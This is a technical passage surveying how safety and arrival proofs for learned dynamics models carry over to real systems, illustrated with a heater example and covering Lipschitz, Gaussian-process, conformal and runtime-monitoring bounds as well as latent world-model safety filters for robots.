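
| Error bound ε | Always within | In the long run within | Certain to reach the goal by |
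|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 degrees | 0 degrees | Step 7 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.25 | Step 9 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 0.4 | Step 13 |
| 0.13 | 2 | 0.65 | No guarantee |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | No guarantee |

Deadlines are more fragile still. The requirement to arrive by step 7 survives errors only up to about 0.02.

Any constant nonzero error d prevents the room from converging to the set temperature, because it moves the resting point to x = 5d. The room can still converge if the error vanishes at the set temperature. For example, if the error is at most 0.1|x|, each step still multiplies |x| by at most 0.9. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) trains a model, a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and combines the Lyapunov conditions with error estimates to prove stability for the unknown system. Any such proof has to deal with the region around the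 equilibrium, where a fixed error matters most.

The amount of model error the heater can tolerate and still reach the goal also varies with the state. Outside the goal, |x| keeps falling as long as the error is less than 0.2|x|, which is 0.4 at two degrees and 0.1 at half a degree. The model can therefore be less accurate far from the goal, and additional data are most useful near the goal's edge.

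### When both functions are known

A checker can prove the accuracy premise if it has formulas for both functions. Mathiesen and colleagues do this for neural approximations of known equations, and *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) does the same for controllers. Model predictive control chooses each input by solving an optimisation problem, which can take too long on a small computer, so a network is trained to approximate the result. A Lipschitz constant converts a bound on the network's input error into a bound on the resulting error in the state. If the network's heater command is off by at most 0.1 units and one unit changes the next temperature by half a degree, then ε = 0.05.

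The engineer first fixes an error bound and designs a predictive controller that tolerates it, then chooses data and trains the network to meet the bound. In the heater example, an engineer who wants arrival would fix ε below 0.1 before collecting any data.

A real room has no formula that a checker can compare with f̂. Its behaviour is known only at the states where someone measured it, so a bound on the model error at other states needs an assumption.

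### Samples and a Lipschitz constant

The most direct assumption limits how fast the error f − f̂ can change. If its Lipschitz constant is L, the largest error at a sample is e, and no state in D is farther than b from a sample, then

ε = L·b + e.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, derive this bound from the triangle inequality.

For the heater, suppose the samples lie between −3 and 3, the largest error at any sample is 0.03, and L = 1. That value of L is valid if, for example, the engineer knows from physics that the real map's slope lies between −0.2 and 1.5, because the model's slopes of 0.8 and 0.5 then differ from the real slope by at most 1. With samples spaced 0.1 apart, every state is within 0.05 of a sample, so ε = 0.03 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.08, and both safety and arrival carry over to the real room. With a spacing of 0.2, ε = 0.13 and only safety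 carries over.

The finer grid has 61 points. With four state variables, a grid with 61 points per side has about 14 million points, but the centre of a cell is then 0.1 from the nearest sample. The bound therefore weakens to 0.13 again, and arrival is no longer guaranteed.

Knuth and colleagues plan within a region D instead of covering the whole state space. D is the union of balls of radius r around the training points, each of which combines a state and a control input. The planner accepts only points at least ε inside the edge of D, so that the real system stays in D after each step. If L is below 1, one nearby training point is enough to confirm that a point is far enough inside. For example, with L = 0.5, e = 0.03 and r = 0.1, ε is at most 0.08, so any point within 0.02 of a training point qualifies. If L is 1 or more, ε exceeds the radius of the ball for any positive e, and the method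 fails.

A planner that corrects its course also keeps errors from accumulating. At each step, the controller of Knuth and colleagues solves for the input that would take the model from the actual state to the next planned state. The real system lands within ε of that planned state each time, so the gap never exceeds ε, however long the plan is. This requires at least as many control inputs as state variables and enough control authority. A robot arm that takes velocity commands meets both requirements, but a car does not.

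The weak point is L, which Knuth and colleagues estimate from data. They draw many pairs of samples in batches, calculate how steeply the error changes between the two points of each pair, and record the steepest value in each batch. They fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and use its upper end plus a safety allowance as L. They set the allowance so that each estimate is at least as large as the true constant with probability 97.5%. The method needs three such constants, so the whole guarantee holds with probability about 93%. That probability covers the entire run, whatever its length.

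The fit is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. A statistical test can reject a poor fit, but it cannot detect a feature that no sample landed in. If the real room had the heater network's spike between 1.50 and 1.51, a state drawn at random between −2 and 2 would have a 0.25% chance of falling in it. A few hundred samples could easily miss it, and the estimated constant would then not account for the spike.

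### Gaussian-process bounds

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) uses a Gaussian process's band μ(x) ± βσ(x) to construct a set that contains the model error with a chosen probability. This assumes that the true function has a bounded norm in the space of functions that the kernel generates. The norm measures a function's irregularity, as defined by the kernel. Given bounds on the norm and the measurement noise, a formula gives a β for which, with high probability, the band contains the true function at all states simultaneously.

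With β = 2 and σ = 0.04 near the data, the heater's error bound βσ would be 0.08. Where σ rises to 0.35, the bound is 0.7, which is too large even for the safety proof. The engineer can therefore define D as the region where βσ is at most the error the proof tolerates.

The cap on the norm plays the same role as the Lipschitz constant, and finite data cannot confirm either one. But the band handles noisy measurements, unlike the method of Knuth and colleagues. They point out that planners based on Gaussian processes have trouble with long horizons, because the predicted uncertainty grows without limit unless a feedback controller is already available.

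### Bounds for most runs

Statistical methods can do without smoothness assumptions, but their guarantees are weaker. The scenario approach can bound the model error with a single coefficient, the largest error in a random sample of states. By the sample-size formula that Samari and colleagues give, 3,164 states are enough to conclude that at least 99% of states drawn from the same distribution have no larger error, with a one-in-a-million chance that this conclusion is wrong.

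The transfer argument needs the error bound to hold at every state the trajectory visits, so a bound that fails at 1% of states can invalidate the argument for a much larger share of starting states. Suppose the real heater's valve sticks whenever the room is between 0.70 and 0.74 degrees too warm, so the temperature stays where it is, and the model is otherwise perfect. This affects only 1% of the states from −2 to 2. But the model also sends trajectories that start between 0.875 and 0.925, 1.15 and 1.25, or 1.7 and 1.9 into this interval. Altogether, almost 10% of starting states lead to the real room getting stuck and never reaching the goal.

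Sampling whole runs instead of single states solves this problem, since a run either meets the requirement or does not. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) build barrier certificates from sampled runs of a trained controller, with upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation. Their theorem requires runs in training and deployment to have the same distribution. They call this assumption trivial, although their introduction lists a mismatch between these distributions among the obstacles to safe reinforcement learning.

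Conformal prediction also works with whole runs. Suppose we record 99 runs of the real room, note the model's largest error in each, and take the 95th smallest of these errors as a bound. If the next run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 runs, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound. The method needs no other assumptions about the model, the room or the distribution of the errors.

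Suppose the 95th smallest number is 0.07. Then, with probability at least 95%, the error stays within 0.07 throughout the next run, and the transfer argument applies to that run. In that case, the room reaches its goal by step 11, provided the recorded runs were at least that long. The requirement to stay there forever does not carry over to the real room, because every recorded run is finite.

The 95% is an average over random draws of both the calibration runs and the next run. A particular set of 99 calibration runs may have unusually small errors and give a bound that fails more than 5% of the time. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) treats these two sources of randomness separately. It starts with a learned value function, which should be positive exactly at the states from which the system stays safe. Conformal prediction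 gives a correction δ, and the engineer trusts only states whose learned value exceeds δ. The engineer also chooses a limit and a confidence level, and with that confidence, the share of unsafe states among the trusted ones is below the limit.

A Lipschitz or Gaussian-process bound holds for every state in D, so it covers any trajectory that stays in D, whichever controller produced it. A scenario or conformal bound covers only most runs drawn like the data, with the same distribution of starting states, the same controller and the same kind of weather.

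### New controllers and the model's worst errors

People usually build a learned model to find a better controller, which will visit different states from the controller that produced the data. The main objection to transferring proofs from the model to the real system is that this change can invalidate the error bound just when it matters. Model exploitation makes the problem worse and can invalidate a statistical bound.

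Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 thermostat settings, all of which would really leave the room 0.6 degrees off after ten steps. The model's predictions for them have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the lowest prediction will typically be about 0.28 degrees. A conformal bound from randomly chosen settings would put the error at no more than about 0.2, so the setting with the lowest prediction appears to end within 0.48 degrees and reach the goal. It actually ends 0.6 degrees off and misses. The bound is correct for 95% of settings, but choosing the lowest prediction has selected one of the other 5%. A bound that holds for every state would also hold for the chosen setting.

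In simulation, Knuth and colleagues measured the effect of leaving the trusted region. They trained a model of a two-variable system on 9,000 points from an L-shaped region, with a guaranteed tracking error of 0.215. Their planner stayed in the region, and its largest deviation from the plan averaged 0.10 over 70 tasks and never exceeded 0.199. An ordinary planner that used the same model but ignored the region deviated by 8.7 on average, even though the comparison gave it the better of two trained models. Plans that stayed in the region also went badly wrong when the controller did not correct the system's course.

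On a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, the same corrections increased the ordinary planner's average deviation from 4.3 to 10.6. The corrections are computed from the model, so outside the data they rely on wrong predictions. In 500 runs around obstacles, the trusted plans never led to a collision, but a plan from the ordinary planner did.

The engineer can recalibrate a statistical bound on model error by recording fresh runs with the new controller. This means running an unproved controller on the real system, and every later change to the controller requires another set of runs. If the engineer tries several controllers and keeps the one with the best calibration result, that result is again subject to selection bias.

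### Proofs for every model that fits the data

A checker can prove a property for every model consistent with the data, instead of proving it for one fitted model and adding an error bound. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that the rate of change has the form A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. If the measurements are exact and sufficiently varied, they determine A completely, and the model has no error. Bounded perturbations in the data leave many matrices possible, and the paper derives conditions under which one neural controller and one neural Lyapunov function work for all of them.

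In the heater example, two measurements can be enough for this. Suppose the engineer knows that the real map is ax + b·max(0, x − 1), with a and b unknown, and that measurements are accurate to 0.02 degrees. The room is measured going from x = −1 to −0.8, so a is between 0.78 and 0.82. It is also measured going from x = 2 to 1.3, so the true next state there is between 1.28 and 1.32. For every a and b that agree with both measurements, each step multiplies |x| by at most 0.82 whenever |x| ≤ 2, so every such room that starts in this range reaches the goal by step 7 and converges to the set temperature.

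The result depends entirely on the assumed form of the model. In the sunny room, the same two experiments give −0.6 and 1.5, which fit a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 perfectly. The fitted model reaches the goal, but the sunny room never does. A third measurement at x = 0, where the formula predicts 0 and the sunny room goes to 0.2, would expose the mistake. Hu and colleagues allow Z to contain functions that turn out to be unnecessary, which lowers the risk of leaving out one that is needed.

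Verification can also use recorded data directly, without a fitted model. *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) expresses the stability and safety conditions for a neural controller in terms of that data. For a linear plant with noise-free, sufficiently varied data, this removes the fitting step but requires the same assumptions as fitting a model.

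### Changing the model and the proof together

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start from the possibility that no single model is right. Before deployment, the designer prepares several candidate models, each with a controller and a safety proof. New candidates come from edits that change the equations, control program and proof together, so every edited model still has a valid proof. In operation, the system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, a program discards the candidates whose predictions contradict what happened. One version of the algorithm also favours actions that would rule out candidates.

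Suppose a room has three candidate models: the heater model, the sunny room and a draughty room that loses an extra 0.2 degrees per step. If the temperature goes from 2 to 1.5, only the sunny room fits. The controller then no longer has to allow for the draught and can, for instance, switch on extra cooling.

The safety theorem requires one of the candidates to be accurate. If the sun adds 0.3 degrees, the first observation contradicts all three, but the guarantee did not cover the action taken before that observation. The method also requires every state to have an action that is safe under all remaining candidates. A longer list of candidates makes it more likely that one is accurate but less likely that some action is safe under all of them.

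### Monitoring a certificate in operation

A simple monitor checks the accuracy premise by comparing each measured state with the model's prediction. For the heater with ε = 0.08, the sunny room's first step goes from 2 to 1.5, but the model predicts 1.3. The error of 0.2 is larger than ε, so the premise is false. With random noise, a single large error is only weak evidence against the premise, so a monitor has to combine evidence from many steps.

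Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a stochastic barrier function B, which should never rise on average. Their evidence score M starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

1 + λ·(B(xₖ₊₁) − B(xₖ)),

where the monitor fixes λ ≥ 0 before seeing the next state. If the certificate is valid, the average factor is at most 1, whatever λ is. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that M ever reaches 1/α to at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm at M = 20, and at most 5% of runs under a valid certificate cause a false alarm, even though the monitor checks at every step.

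The choice of λ determines how soon the alarm is triggered. With λ = 1/B(xₖ), the score is B's current value divided by its starting value. For B = x²/9, a room that starts 0.5 degrees off triggers the alarm when it is 2.24 degrees off, in time to intervene. A room that starts one degree off would trigger it only at 4.47 degrees, long after becoming unsafe. Cao and colleagues therefore adjust λ to the recent trend in B. They simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starts on two systems with invalid certificates. At the standard threshold, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in more than 5% of runs from about 80% of the starts, while the simple ratio did so from 18% of the starts on one system and 24% on the other. On two systems with valid certificates, the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in at most 0.9% of runs from any start.

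An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition no longer holds, not a prediction of danger. In one test, a disturbance set off alarms in 47% of runs, but none of the runs became unsafe. A run can also become unsafe without an alarm, because the certificate guarantees safety only with a certain probability.

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns images and a written instruction into movements. They introduced six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and locked the arm's brakes whenever the monitor raised an alarm.

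| 180 runs with faults | No intervention | Stop at the alarm | After updating the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm left the permitted workspace | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 | 101 |

In some of the remaining 19 cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The result also depends on a sensitive alarm setting. With the standard threshold, 40 runs left the workspace. The sensitive setting lowers the threshold early in a run, which raises the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although no fault-free run triggered one. The last column comes from the same tasks and starting positions as the others, so it does not measure how the updated policy would handle new faults.

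The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. Dividing a 5% limit equally among 1,000 runs would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it would raise the threshold in each run from 20 to 20,000, so real faults would take longer to detect.

### Certifying advanced AI through a world model

Some researchers hope to certify much more capable AI systems with the same argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Such a proof applies to the real world only if the accuracy and containment premises hold, and here the system being modeled may include people, markets and living cells.

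Critics focus on this step. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to formal models, and that nobody can expect models of the physical world to be complete and accurate enough to support strong guarantees against the main threats from AI. Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact if it includes a wide enough range of possible outcomes. But widening the range can make some properties harder to prove. In the heater example, at ε = 0.13, the proof of safety still holds but the proof of arrival fails. With a wide enough range, an AI system might have no action left that is both useful and provably safe. The supporters' argument is therefore strongest for narrow uses, such as controlling one machine, where engineers can measure the error and keep the system inside the region they measured.

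## Models learned from images, whose states have no physical units

An engineer can compare the heater model's prediction with a thermometer reading and get an error in degrees. Many robot tasks have no comparable measurement. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) considers a robot arm that has to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The physical state would include the position of every sweet and the shape of the soft bag, which no sensor on the robot measures. The paper therefore uses a latent world model, which replaces the physical state with a vector computed from camera images.

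### From images to vectors

An encoder network E computes a vector z = E(o) from an image o, and a predictor network computes the next vector from z and the robot's input u. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model for a simulated arm with two joints. Its encoder compresses an image of 224 × 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, into five numbers. One image does not show how fast the arm is moving, so the state also includes the change in each number since the previous image, for ten numbers in total.

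Nath and colleagues train the two networks together to reduce the error between the predicted vector and the encoding of the next image. An encoder that sent every image to the same vector would make this error zero, so they add a penalty that keeps the vectors spread out. To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal and searches for inputs whose predicted vectors come close to the goal's vector. The robot carries out the first input, takes a new image and plans again. The arm reached its goal in 83.5% of trials, but in only 24.5% when they trained the predictor on single steps instead of chains of five.

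The notions from the heater example all have counterparts among the vectors:

| Notion | Heater | Latent world model |
|---|---|---|
| Start set | −2 to 2 degrees | Encodings of all possible first images |
| Unsafe set | 3 degrees off or more | Vectors that a classifier marks as unsafe |
| Goal | Within 0.5 degrees | Vectors close to the encoding of a goal image |
| Model error | Degrees | Distance between the predicted vector and the next encoding |

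No formula describes the set of images a camera could take, so a checker cannot divide the set of starting states into boxes. Nath and colleagues instead start from the encoding of the current image, and their guarantee covers one plan from that vector. A network trained on labelled images defines the unsafe set, so its classification errors are also errors in the safety requirement.

The size of the model error means little without a scale. If an engineer multiplies every state vector by two and adjusts the predictor to match, the model makes the same predictions, but its error doubles.

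### Two situations with the same vector

Suppose a checker finds an invariant set of vectors that contains the encodings of all starting situations and no vector that the classifier marks as unsafe. If the set remains invariant despite the model's error, the encodings of the real images stay inside it forever. This proves the real system safe only if no unsafe situation has an encoding in the set. The proof fails, for example, if the encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same vector in the set.

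Suppose a camera films the heated room's thermometer and heating element. The real situation is a pair (x, y), where x is the room's deviation from the set temperature and y is how many degrees hotter than normal the element is. The encoder keeps x and drops y, so z = x, and the predictor is the heater map f̂, which predicts x exactly. The set |z| ≤ 2 is then invariant and the model error is zero. But dust has blocked the element's fan, so y grows by 10% at every step, and the element catches fire at y = 50. If y starts at 0, it stays there, but if it starts at 10, the element catches fire at step 17. The vectors are the same in both cases, and so are the inputs chosen by any controller that sees only the vectors, so no monitor of vectors and inputs can tell the two cases apart.

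Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a continuous-time system of this kind and prove that no certificate on its vectors exists. Their impossibility result needs a dropped quantity that leaves no trace in the vectors, grows without limit and makes the system ever less safe as it grows. Changing any one of these in the heated room can make a proof possible:

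- If the element also warms the room by 0.01y per step, y shows up as a prediction error. A monitor can recover it by multiplying that error by 100, although a measurement error of 0.02 degrees then becomes an error of 2 degrees in y.
- If each step keeps 90% of y and adds 2|x|, then y can never rise above 40 while |x| ≤ 2, provided it starts below 40. The invariant set for x now also rules out the fire.
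- If y counts the element's hours of use and safety does not depend on them, its growth does no harm.

For cases where a certificate can exist, they prove a bound. Let h be the true safety value, which is negative when the system is unsafe, and let φ be a barrier on vectors that is positive for safe ones, the opposite of the sign convention used for B. For each vector, pick one real state with that encoding as a reference, and require φ to be at most h there. Then at all times

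h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D).

Here γ bounds the error in the model's rate of change, L is the steepest slope of φ, and α sets how fast the barrier condition lets φ fall. Doubling all the vectors doubles γ and halves L, so the first term does not depend on their scale. D, the fiber defect, is the most that h can fall between a reference state and another reachable state with the same vector. In the room where y stays below 40, with h = 50 − y and y = 0 as the reference, D is at most 40. The barrier therefore needs a reserve of 40 out of a possible 50. If the element caught fire at 30, the largest possible reserve would be 30, so the bound could not prove safety.

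An encoder with an accurate predictor can still have a large D. Mootz and colleagues simulated a cart that balances a pole on a track four metres long, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. In two runs with identical vectors, the carts left opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.

They then trained 60 small encoders on the cart's true state, half of them with an extra training term that rewarded keeping the cart's position recoverable from the vector. These 30 had a higher average model error, 1.29 against 0.96, but their median estimate of D was 0.03 instead of 0.80, on a scale where the safest state has h = 1. With α = 4, the estimated bound left some usable safe region for 29 of the 30, and for none of the 29 other encoders that they could evaluate. With α = 1, it did so for only 3 of the 30. All the estimates come from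 samples, so none of the encoders has a certificate. In simulation, 59 of the 60 kept the cart on the track, so the encoders differed more in what one can prove about them than in how they behaved.

For linear systems, an engineer can check before training whether D will be finite. One calculation finds the directions of the state that grow over time and cannot be recovered from the vectors. For D to be finite, h must not depend on any of these hidden, growing directions. The result assumes that no hidden direction lies exactly between growth and decay, and that the visible part of the state stays bounded.

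### Filters that override the controller

Nakamura and colleagues introduced latent safety filters in 2025. The filter monitors any controller, including a human operator, and takes over when the next action would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a robot that has yanked the bag up too hard will spill the sweets whatever it does next, even though none has fallen yet.

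A classifier ℓ(z) gives negative scores to vectors of visible failures. The filter then needs a function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next vector for input u. V(z) is the lowest score the robot will ever meet if it does its best to avoid failure, so a negative V means that failure is unavoidable. If V were exact, the vectors with V ≥ 0 would form an invariant set under the best inputs. At each step the filter predicts the next vector for the proposed action and hands control to a learned safety policy if V there is too low. In one of their models a vector has 544 numbers, far too many for a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. They note that even an exact V would give an assurance only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier.

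The easiest test was a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle. Out of 250 starting states where safety was possible, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240, and a filter that knew the true state did so in 246. In a simulated task where an arm lifts a block from between two others without toppling them, the share of runs with a toppled block fell from 36% to 20%, and completed lifts rose from 64% to 80%. On the real arm with the Skittles, a controller trained on bad demonstrations spilled 63.6% less often with the filter, which corresponds to a fall from 11 to 4 runs out of 15. All but one of the remaining spills lost less than 5% of the bag. These are useful improvements, but the filter still allowed spills in about a quarter of runs, so it has not produced an invariant set of the real system.

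### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

A filter that cannot tell safe from unsafe situations can still avoid accidents by refusing both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use recorded actions labelled by their real outcomes to measure how many safe actions are refused this way. They group similar vectors and similar actions into 900 cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell. To accept none of the unsafe actions in the data, such a filter must refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe actions there. The share of all safe actions that fall in these cells, which they call the overlap, is therefore the smallest share the filter can refuse while accepting no unsafe action.

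Their test is a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a maze with a block in a random place. The encoders receive images, which show the block, and the ball's position and speed. They compared three ways of using the safety labels, each with a trained classifier whose threshold they calibrated to accept at most 2% of unsafe actions:

| | Classifier on the planner's vector | World model also trained on safety labels | Separate encoder trained on safety labels |
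|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Accepted, among those caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached (72% without a filter) | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs ending against a wall (37% without a filter) | 1% | 0% | 6% |

The planner's vector had lost the block's position. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's vector gave both scenes the same decision every time, while the filter on the separate encoder's vector judged both correctly in 86% of pairs. The 2% limit still held for the planner's vector because it covers all unsafe actions together, and the ball's position and speed are enough to predict many collisions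 with walls. An engineer who cared mainly about the block would find the overall figure misleading.

The overlap depends on cell size. With twice as many groups of vectors, it falls to 84–86% for the planner's vector and 37% for the separate encoder's. The overlap also doesn't limit the calibrated filters, because their classifiers can make different decisions within a cell. The results come from one maze and one world model, and the 2% limit covers random actions like those in the recordings, not the actions a planner proposes.

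### Planning with calibrated error sets

*Pixels to Proofs* uses reachable sets in latent space instead of the learned function V. Nath and colleagues calibrate three things by conformal prediction: an ellipsoid that should contain the predictor's one-step error, a region of familiar vectors, and the classifier's threshold. They raise the threshold until at most a chosen share of held-out images that violate the requirement pass as safe. The planner then searches for a sequence of inputs and a feedback controller, and computes a tube, made up of a set of vectors around each planned step that should contain the real encoding. The whole tube must lie in the familiar region and on the safe side of the threshold.

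Their theorem concerns the tubes. With probability at least 1 − δ, all encodings stay inside them for the T steps of a plan, on three conditions:

- The error score at each step is exchangeable with the calibration scores, meaning that no ordering of them is more likely than another.
- The error set at the state the robot actually reaches lies inside the set that the planner used for the planned state. This holds automatically in two of the three tasks, where one ellipsoid serves for all states.
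- The feedback controller keeps the encodings in the tubes for every error in those sets.

The method allows each step a failure probability of δ/T, and these add up to at most δ. The controllers met their requirements far more often than those without tubes in two of the tasks, all of them simulated:

| | Two-jointed arm | Arm moving a cube | Two arms moving a rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Keep one joint out of a range of angles | Keep the gripper below 9 cm | Clear a bump on the table |
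| Calibration setting δ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Steps per plan | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Safe | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Safe and reached the goal | 100% | 94% | 89% |
| The same for the best planner with constraints but no tubes | 97% | 28% | 69% |
| Safe with a latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |

If these settings are read as the failure probability of a whole plan, they guarantee that a plan avoids failure with probability at least 90% for the first two tasks and 60% for the rope. The observed rates are higher, but each comes from about 35 runs. A plan lasts between a tenth and half a second, and the theorem doesn't cover a whole run. For the rope, the allowed failure probability is 4% per step, so summing it over the steps gives no guarantee beyond 25 steps, and the recorded rope movements last about 80.

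The conditions are also hard to meet. Nath and colleagues calibrated on the expert runs they had trained on, where the predictor's errors may be smaller than on new images. The planner's actions may also differ from the expert's. The tubes come from a linear approximation of the predictor around the plan, and the calibrated ellipsoid does not include the approximation's error.

The classifier has a separate guarantee, which covers a violating image drawn in the same way as the calibration images. Model exploitation can undermine this guarantee too, because the planner favours routes that the classifier accepts, including those it accepts wrongly. To claim that the real rope clears the bump, both guarantees must hold jointly along the planned route, and the theorem does not combine them. The test with a real rope used the planner without tubes or safety constraints.

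### Disturbances without physical meaning

For the heater, an engineer can allow for noise of up to 0.4 degrees, but no such limit is available when the vector's entries have no physical meaning. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The amount of oil on the spatula affects the result, but it is not an entry in the vector. A planner that guards against every small change to the predicted vector also guards against vectors that match no possible scene, so it may reject safe actions.

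They therefore train a model that predicts a probability distribution over next vectors, and consider all distributions within a given distance of the predicted one. They exclude vectors unlike any in the training data and use conformal calibration to choose the size of the remaining set. An adversary searches this set for the worst outcome while the robot searches for the action that does best against it. On a real arm, this reduced the failure rate of a latent safety filter from 44% to 13%. Using the model to choose among actions proposed by another controller raised the success rate from 35% to 70%. These are measured rates, not bounds, and the adversary's search is approximate, so it can miss the worst case.

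### Verifiable by design, or only statistically

Some researchers argue that engineers should build world models for verification instead of checking them afterwards. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that an agent should learn a simplified model that a model checker can analyse, and keep estimating how far this model differs from the agent's environment. For example, if a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut that looks safe because it has never seen the forklifts that use it, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and concedes that current estimates of this difference are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment.

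*Reduced-Order Models* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes tying the vectors to physics. Engineers have long described a data centre's air temperatures as a weighted sum of a few patterns extracted from measurements. The weights serve as a latent state, and engineers bound the prediction error analytically before a controller uses the prediction. For systems that must not fail, Ghosh requires the model either to predict an action's effect within a certified tolerance or to signal that it cannot. However, the older methods combined patterns only linearly, needed their constants measured again for every building, and had certified horizons of only seconds.

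Physics gives stronger guarantees than sampling where it applies. Temperatures have units, engineers can check them with a sensor, and if the encoder is linear, they can calculate what it discards. Physics helps much less with a soft bag of sweets, because nobody has usable equations for its motion or for the camera's view of it. Any bound on the error for new images then depends on samples and on the assumption that new situations resemble them. For models learned purely from images, the evidence so far supports only statistical guarantees.

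The encoder's design still matters within those limits, because calibration cannot restore information the encoder dropped. In the room with the blocked fan, the encoder would map images of burning and safe elements to the same vectors, so a classifier calibrated to catch the fires would have to reject almost everything. In both studies by Mootz and colleagues, the improvement came from training the encoder to keep the relevant quantity.

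### Arrival is measured, not proved

None of this work proves a liveness property. Nath and colleagues report how often their robots reached the goal, but their planner does not require the last tube to lie inside the goal. Even if it did, that would prove arrival by a deadline, which is a safety property. Their method cannot cover unlimited time, because the failure probability allowed per step shrinks as the horizon grows. With the 100,000 calibration steps they used for the two-jointed arm and δ = 0.1, the error set becomes infinite for horizons longer than 10,000 steps.

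A liveness proof would need a ranking function on vectors, and the distance to the goal's vector is a poor candidate. In the hardest task tested by Nath and colleagues, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the planner succeeded in only 52% of trials. They attribute this to its reliance on that distance and suggest learning one that reflects the number of steps to the goal. Along the best route, such a distance would fall by one at each step, as a ranking function should, but nobody has yet proved this for a learned distance. The encoder would also have to keep whatever distinguishes the goal from other situations, because otherwise the vector could match the goal's before the robot has reached the goal.

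Safety filters can even keep a system from reaching its goal. In the maze, the filter on the planner's vector made the ball brake so often that it neither collided nor reached the goal in 61% of the runs where the goal was reachable.
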